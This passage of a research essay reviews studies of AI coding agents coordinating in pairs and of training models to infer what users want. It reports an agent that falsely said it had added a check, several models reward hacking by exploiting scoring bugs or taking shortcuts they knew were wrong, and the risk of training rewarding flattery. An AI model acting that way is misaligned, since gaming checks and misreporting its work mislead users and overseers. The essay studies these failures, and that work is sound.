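The agents exchanged ten messages totalling over 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit lines 1161 to 1230. The second agent then added both settings and reported that `case_sensitive` defaulted to `True`. It should have defaulted to `False`, to match the library's existing sort filter. The first agent had mentioned this, but neither noticed the discrepancy, and the pair failed.

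Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents agreed on where to edit but not on what the code should do. The agents' instructions probably encouraged this. The agents were told to prevent merge conflicts and to coordinate by exact file paths and line numbers, but were given no similar instruction to agree on defaults or behaviour. Still, a competent programmer who read that report would have had a good chance of spotting the wrong default.

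### Pairs compared with single agents

For comparison, one agent did both features alone:

| | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% |

The two leading models succeeded a little over half as often in pairs as they did alone. Weak coding can't explain all of this drop, because in the version of the study that Khatua and colleagues presented in October 2026, the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone.

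The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication, but this didn't raise their success rate when the evaluators' software repaired conflicts between their changes. GPT-5 pairs passed 27.9% of tasks whether or not they could send messages, and Claude pairs did slightly worse with messages. With an ordinary merge alone, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4% with messages and 13.9% without. The messages helped the agents avoid conflicts, but mostly ones the software could repair anyway.

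Larger groups did worse. On 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

### Three causes of failure

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely and attributed 21 to wrong expectations about the partner, 16 to broken commitments and 13 to poor communication. With so few runs, the order could easily be different in another sample.

The clearest failures of theory of mind are wrong expectations, where one agent had said plainly what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In one exchange, an agent warned its partner that there would be a merge conflict if they both added the `guid` type, a pattern for recognising a kind of identifier. The partner answered that it would add the complete section, including "your guid type". The merged program kept the partner's version, which lacked the curly braces the pattern needed, and the tests failed.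 Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) comments that a human colleague would be unlikely to do this, because it would damage the other person's trust.

The partner had evidently read the warning, since it referred to the type by name. So it may have known what the other agent planned and failed to act on it, which would be another example of the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. Khatua and colleagues suggest another explanation, that training makes models wary of claims they can't check, and neither agent can see the other's copy of the project. That might explain some duplicated work, but the partner in this exchange showed no sign of doubt.

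Broken commitments have less to do with understanding others. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had reasonably relied on the report. The mistake was in the agent's own work or in its beliefs about that work.

A team can guard against this without any theory of mind, for instance by making agents paste the code they claim to have written. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose recording each promise in a form that software can check:

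```
C(testing agent, coding agent, pull request submitted, test results available)
```

Once there is a pull request, the testing agent owes the coding agent test results. If the results don't arrive, the system could give the job to someone else. This is a design, presented without experiments on how well it works.

The communication failures may not all have the same cause. One agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer, and both continued on assumptions that might not match. Ignoring a question may be simple neglect. But agents also sent messages that were vague or too late to be useful, and avoiding that requires some idea of what the reader needs to know and when.

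Some pairs did coordinate well. They divided the work by role or by exact line ranges, and both agents confirmed the division. In the best negotiations, one agent proposed complete alternatives for what each agent would do, so the other only had to choose. Khatua and colleagues found such behaviour rare. Sending a plan in the first turn also helped. Pairs that did so had merge conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the others.

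### How human pairs do

The January 2026 version of *CooperBench* contrasted the agents with human teams but didn't test any human teams. It relied on the general claim that adding teammates usually makes people more productive. This is a weak basis for the comparison, since extra people can also slow a software project down.

The October version compares agents with pairs of human developers working under the same constraints on coordination. The human pairs solved nine out of ten tasks, while the agents solved three out of ten. Even if there were only ten tasks, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time if people and agents were equally good. So splitting these tasks between two programmers isn't what makes them hard.

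People may put more effort into finding out what their teammates know. *TeamBench* (2026) reports that, in 40 sessions, human teams spent more effort than other groups coordinating information that one role or another lacked. People paired with agents often just approved the work quickly.

The October version adds a more mundane reason for the agents' difficulty: they have trouble using version control, the software that tracks and combines changes.

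### Newer models and better-organised teams

The gap has shrunk in at least one setup. In May 2026 the benchmark's own project, CooperBench (2026), repeated the test with GPT-5.5 in Codex:

| | Tasks passed |
| --- | --- |
| Two equal agents who can fetch each other's code | 51% |
| One agent, both features | 56% |
| A lead agent and a second agent, with a shared task list and notes | 61% |

The pair was now about five points behind the single agent, while the GPT-5 pair had been 20 points behind. The better model may have narrowed the gap, but so may the agents' new ability to see each other's code. The harness may matter too. When the project ran about 50 of the tasks in a different harness, the single agent passed 56% and the pair 42%.

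*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that an ordinary pair did worse than a single agent using the same model. The single agent solved 26 of 47 tasks.

Organising the agents removes the deficit more reliably. In the GPT-5.5 test, the lead typically kept working for about two minutes after the other agent had finished, combining the two features and rerunning the tests. This is a sensible arrangement that human teams also use, but the lead can read both pieces of code and fix any clashes, so it has much less need to predict what its partner will do.

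Du and colleagues built a system that lets agents turn recurring problems into rules that the software enforces, such as requiring a review before anyone changes shared code. A pair using this system solved 28 of the 47 tasks, which made up the ordinary pair's deficit but was not clearly better than the single agent's 26. On the full benchmark, the system passed 79% after Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If they are right about those tasks, most of the earlier scores are too low. But the single agents faced the same broken tasks, so these probably don't explain the gap between single agents and pairs.

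Another approach is to prevent overlap before the agents start. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem, in which a planner gives the agents separate parts of the code and sets the merge order. This worked better than warning agents about conflicts, and a vague warning worked about as well as no warning.

CooperBench's researchers told Stanford HAI that agents will need training to collaborate, because better prompts won't be enough. Some early evidence suggests that training can help. In *CoRe-Code* (2026), which tested three small models, reinforcement learning made a planning agent's plans more useful to the agents that carried them out. But those agents worked on one shared task, so none of them had to discover that another agent had a different goal.

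### Two developers with different goals

Coding agents often share a codebase in large projects, where each developer may send an agent to work without knowing what the others have asked for. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 tasks around this situation in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In the clashing tasks, both requests change the same code in incompatible ways. For example, one developer wants to choose which fields a function returns, another wants compact output, and both agents use the same argument position for their setting. Two separate settings would satisfy both developers. In the connected tasks, one agent's code has to work with the other's, so they must agree on names and data formats.

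Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 clashing and 35 connected tasks:

| | Clashing requests | Connected requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents who know they have a partner | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents who can send messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, but each sees the other's request | 56% | 83% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |

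An agent that doesn't know it has a partner can't be expected to predict what the partner will do. But agents that could message each other did little better, although either could have forwarded its request in the first message. Showing the agents each other's requests helped a great deal, but that version also told them to solve both problems together, and in 15% of the conversations one agent did all the work.

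The agents usually discussed the right part of the code and reached a concrete agreement in most conversations. But only a little over a fifth of their messages reached the recipient before it began editing, and about a third went unread. Unlike the agents in CooperBench, the agents in this test had to check for messages themselves, so automatic delivery might help. Some pairs agreed on a good design but still failed because each agent left the merging to the other.

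Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that require coordination, so their results don't show how often such clashes happen in practice. They also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, but six combinations of newer open models and harnesses showed the same large drop on clashing requests.

Letting agents work one after the other avoids most of the trouble, but it would be far too slow for a company with hundreds of them. Oddly, agents that could see the history of their predecessor's edits overwrote them in 30% of hand-offs, compared with 15% for agents that couldn't. The transcripts suggest that agents compared the earlier edits with their own request, took them for failed attempts at it, and replaced them. They apparently didn't consider that whoever made the edits might have wanted something else. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour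 and built on it.

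## Training models to work out what users want

CooperBench argues that agents need training to collaborate, and others say the same about understanding users. On this view, an agent that writes the double-charging retry loop needs practice at working out what people want, rather than a longer context window or a different architecture, and its developers have given it very little of that practice.

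### A shortage of suitable tasks

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate software engineering, has made a similar argument since 2025. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) called the narrowness of current agents "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A good set of tests can grade a pull request automatically, but it is much harder to grade how well an agent serves a customer who has no full specification in mind. Models therefore get little practice at serving such customers.

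In June 2026 the company was more specific, naming poor theory of mind as one of the main things keeping models from being good software engineers, in a post that Backlist (2026) reproduces. Its chief technology officer, Ege Erdil, gives an example in Mechanize's recorded discussion *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*. An agent builds a pop-up window with a text box. If a user selects the text by dragging the mouse and releases the button just outside the window, the program treats this as a click outside, closes the window and loses the text. Tests rarely include this movement, and Erdil says models rarely anticipate it.

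Mechanize also gave models 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, an old handheld games console. Most models only checked that games started, and none played one. Their emulators usually started games well but worked badly once somebody played. I doubt this shows poor theory of mind. The models surely know that people play games on a console, and may have skipped playing them because that is awkward to do through text commands.

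Mechanize builds training environments, which are tasks with graders attached, and AI companies use them to train models. It therefore profits if labs decide that better tasks are what they lack. But Erdil doesn't blame the tasks for everything. In the same discussion, he calls the way models handle memory one of the fundamental obstacles to replacing human workers. (Dwarkesh Patel, who made a similar argument about frozen weights, is among the investors that Mechanize lists.)

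Some academics, including two who helped create SWE-bench, make much the same complaint about training. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that it rewards agents for finishing tasks on their own, and that models start writing code without inferring unstated constraints.

### What a hidden test rewards

In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt with the rest:

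```
signal = (reward − average reward) / spread of the rewards
```

A positive signal makes everything the model did in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the payment request, and the hidden tests check only that a failed charge gets retried. The next table shows the rewards under three ways of grading. The second adds reward terms for the model's questions, taken from *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). An attempt gains 0.05 if the user can easily answer everything the model asks. It loses 0.1 for each question he can't answer and 0.5 for each one that makes him look something up. The total can't exceed 1. The third also tests what happens when the provider takes the money but its reply gets lost.

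| Attempt | Tests only | Tests and question terms | The same, with a lost-reply test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes the loop that charges twice, asks nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks about bank transfers, then reuses one identifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes the colleague look up the provider's rules, then reuses one identifier | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Writes code that doesn't run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With tests only, the average is 0.75, so the loop that charges customers twice gets the same positive signal as the careful solutions. The question terms discourage the third attempt but don't separate the first from the second. Only adding the extra test does that, because the average is then 0.375, with the first attempt below it and the second well above it.

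So rewarding good questions isn't enough if the grader doesn't measure what the answers change. Whoever builds the task also has to think of the lost reply, which is what the agent is supposed to learn to do.

Bad tests can teach a model the wrong skill. Erdil says many tasks scraped from public projects have tests nobody could pass from the description alone, like the SWE-bench test that required the name `get_annotation`. Training on such tasks rewards a model for guessing what the test's author had in mind. His colleague Max Niederman says models have become pretty good at this. If he is right, models can learn to anticipate what a person has in mind when training rewards it. But here that person is the test's author, not the user, and Erdil thinks the skill carries over poorly to other kinds of work.

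### Training with simulated users

Researchers can train an agent on vague requests by hiding part of the task description and letting a user simulator supply it when asked, as in the Ambig-SWE tests. The original grader can still grade the work automatically, and the agent scores better if it finds out what is missing. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses this approach and also varies how much the agent may ask.

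A grader that scores each reply separately would still undervalue questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply contains code based on several wrong assumptions, and another asks what the user needs. Both replies score zero on the task because neither contains correct code, and a model judging helpfulness rates the reply with code higher.

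CollabLLM instead has a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns after each reply and scores the result. The question then gets a much higher reward because it leads to correct code. This training raised a small Llama model's pass rate on coding problems from 9.3% to 14.0%, while a prompt that encouraged questions raised it only to 11.0%. The model also learned to ask too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but its accuracy at recognising clear ones fell from 90% to 72%.

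*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used eight environments, with tasks such as guessing what a user is thinking of or booking a trip that suits preferences he hasn't mentioned. It trained models on five and held out three for testing. Training raised the average score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.29 to 0.53, above GPT-4o's 0.44, but most of the gain came from environments it had trained in. In the held-out environment that required working out a user's real intention, which uses a different scale, its score rose only from 1.74 to 1.81.

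Sun and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ToM-SWE, come closest to the payment request. They trained a model with 36 billion weights to find the functions that a vague bug report requires changing. Besides the task and the questions, they rewarded it for respecting the simulated user's preferences, such as wanting all questions at the beginning. The scores are out of 100:

| | Found the right functions | Cost the user little effort | Followed the user's preferences |
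| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on the task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained on all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

This is good evidence for the mechanism. Rewarding only the task made the model better at the task but worse at respecting people's preferences, while rewarding all three barely reduced its performance on the task. The fully trained model also asked a question about every vague report but seldom about precise ones, a distinction that several models in the Ambig-SWE tests couldn't make. Its success rate at writing complete fixes rose from 29% to about 36% for vague reports and fell from 56% to 53% for precise ones.

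### Do real users benefit?

In CollabLLM's trial with real people, 201 participants wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with an AI assistant. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original and finished 10.4% faster. The benefit therefore carried over to real people, although the trial didn't test programming.

UserRL's trained models did better with people than with simulated users in two guessing games, because people gave more generous hints. In one game, the smaller model scored 0.78 with people and 0.61 with simulated users. Qian and colleagues tested only their trained models with people, so the higher scores are not evidence that the training helped.

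Sun and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience work through SWE-bench tasks with three agents:

| | Overall rating | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 3.45 | 70% |
| After training | 3.75 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85% |

People preferred the trained agent to the original, and in 79% of cases they thought the number of questions was about right. But it solved hardly any more problems than the original, perhaps because it had practised finding functions rather than writing fixes. Some participants complained that its questions were generic and that it went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. The participants could see the full problem description and the original fix, so they were better informed than the colleague who wants retries.

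Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested what happens when users are less informative, though with shop and booking tasks rather than code. Their simulated users answered fully, but up to 40% of the sentences never reached the agent. A model trained with no sentences missing succeeded at 53.9% of the shop tasks when it received everything the users said, and 41.2% when sentences were missing. Training with missing sentences didn't help, and neither did a prompt that made the model ask five times as often after it missed something.

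One reason may be that GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so a useful question counts as much as a pointless search. Bao and colleagues' own method has the agent write down what it needs, what is missing and how it is getting it. Training then compares attempts that reached the same situation, making it clearer which step helped. This raised a small model's success on the booking tasks with the bad line from 72.0% to 76.8%. The gain is modest and the users were simulated, but it suggests that asking more questions isn't enough unless the agent learns which ones to ask.

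### Knowing what users want and doing something else

These methods help an agent that doesn't know what the user wants, but sometimes the agent does know. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), several models got impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the setup, which developers call reward hacking. The models showed awareness that users wouldn't want such strategies, and disavowed them when METR asked. METR concluded that the cause wasn't an inability to understand users.

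A model's answer after a task doesn't prove that it considered the user during the task. *BAITBENCH* (August 2026) examined the runs themselves. It put optional shortcuts into machine-learning tasks, and agents ignored them in 42.9% of runs. A judge model checked the runs where agents took the shortcuts for signs that the agents knew what they were doing. For six of the seven agents, it found such signs in 88% to 100% of these runs.

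A model can be aware of a shortcut without knowing that the user would object. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its runs and questioned whether it was valid in only 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 35% of its runs but submitted the result anyway, and those runs are the clearest cases of a model using a shortcut it knew was wrong.

Telling a model what people want may change little. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a reward-hacking rate of 80% on one task with its original prompt, and 95% when the prompt also asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

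Erdil describes a milder version from everyday work. Agents often run a command that takes ten minutes, keep only the last ten lines of its output, and then have to run it again because they needed more. He says a rule against this in CLAUDE.md works for a few turns before the habit returns. He attributes the habit to training, where space in the context window was scarce but taking longer carried no penalty. This is one engineer's experience, and in other tests agents followed written rules through dozens of tasks. Still, his explanation would account for why some rules are much harder to enforce than others.

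*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) would put the double-charging loop in the same category. It treats a prompt as an incomplete version of what the user has in mind, which it compares to Naur's program theory, and says an agent is reward hacking if it satisfies the prompt but violates the user's intention. This definition lumps together two failures that need different fixes. An agent that never thought of lost replies needs practice at anticipating them. If it thought of them but wrote the loop anyway because the tests would pass, understanding the colleague better wouldn't help, and its developers should stop rewarding such code.

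### Approval as a teacher

Training with simulated users has weaknesses. Erdil says that hundreds of them will behave much alike unless somebody scripts the variety, whereas real users behave in ways nobody planned. Simulated users also tend to object at different moments from real developers. It is reassuring that Sun and colleagues' agent did nearly as well or better with four other language models playing the user, but that test included no real users.

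Developers could learn from real conversations instead. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message as the teacher. In their example, a user asks for YES or NO and gets "YES, water is wet", then complains that he wanted only YES or NO. The method shows the model this complaint and calculates how it would have changed the probability of each token in the original answer:

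```
signal = log P(token | conversation, next message)
         − log P(token | conversation)
```

The model gives the extra words a lower probability when its input includes the complaint, so training discourages them. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions, and from 14.0 to 15.5 on hard mathematics and coding questions. With unfiltered conversations, the second score fell to 13.4.

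A model can also learn the wrong thing from a user's reaction. If the colleague tries the checkout once and writes "great, thanks", this method would have no basis for discouraging the loop. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-up messages may reward evasive or misleading answers. In Sun and colleagues' study, people rated the trained agent almost as highly as GPT-5, although it solved far fewer problems. An agent trained on such ratings might learn to be pleasant and ask thoughtful questions without writing better code. But users don't always like flattery. One participant in the CollabLLM trial complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

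Using a model as the judge introduces its own distortions. MIRI describes a case at OpenAI in which a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores began to mention such creatures, later models were trained on the earlier models' outputs, and several ended up persistently mentioning creatures.

A model that perfectly predicted what the average user wants could still be wrong about a particular team. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) tries to address this by keeping the reward for general quality separate from the reward for each user's preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues also adapted a model to one simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, the judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model's answers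 changed to match.

The objection may matter less than it seems for general working habits. When Huang, Du and Lan gave agents guidance drawn from many developers, it worked at least as well as a profile of the developer each agent was working for, so a model trained on typical developers could learn many of these habits. But such training can't teach the model that the bank blocks a card after the third attempt. For a single fact like that, adding a line to the instruction file takes less work than retraining the model, and the line is much easier to correct when the bank changes its rule.
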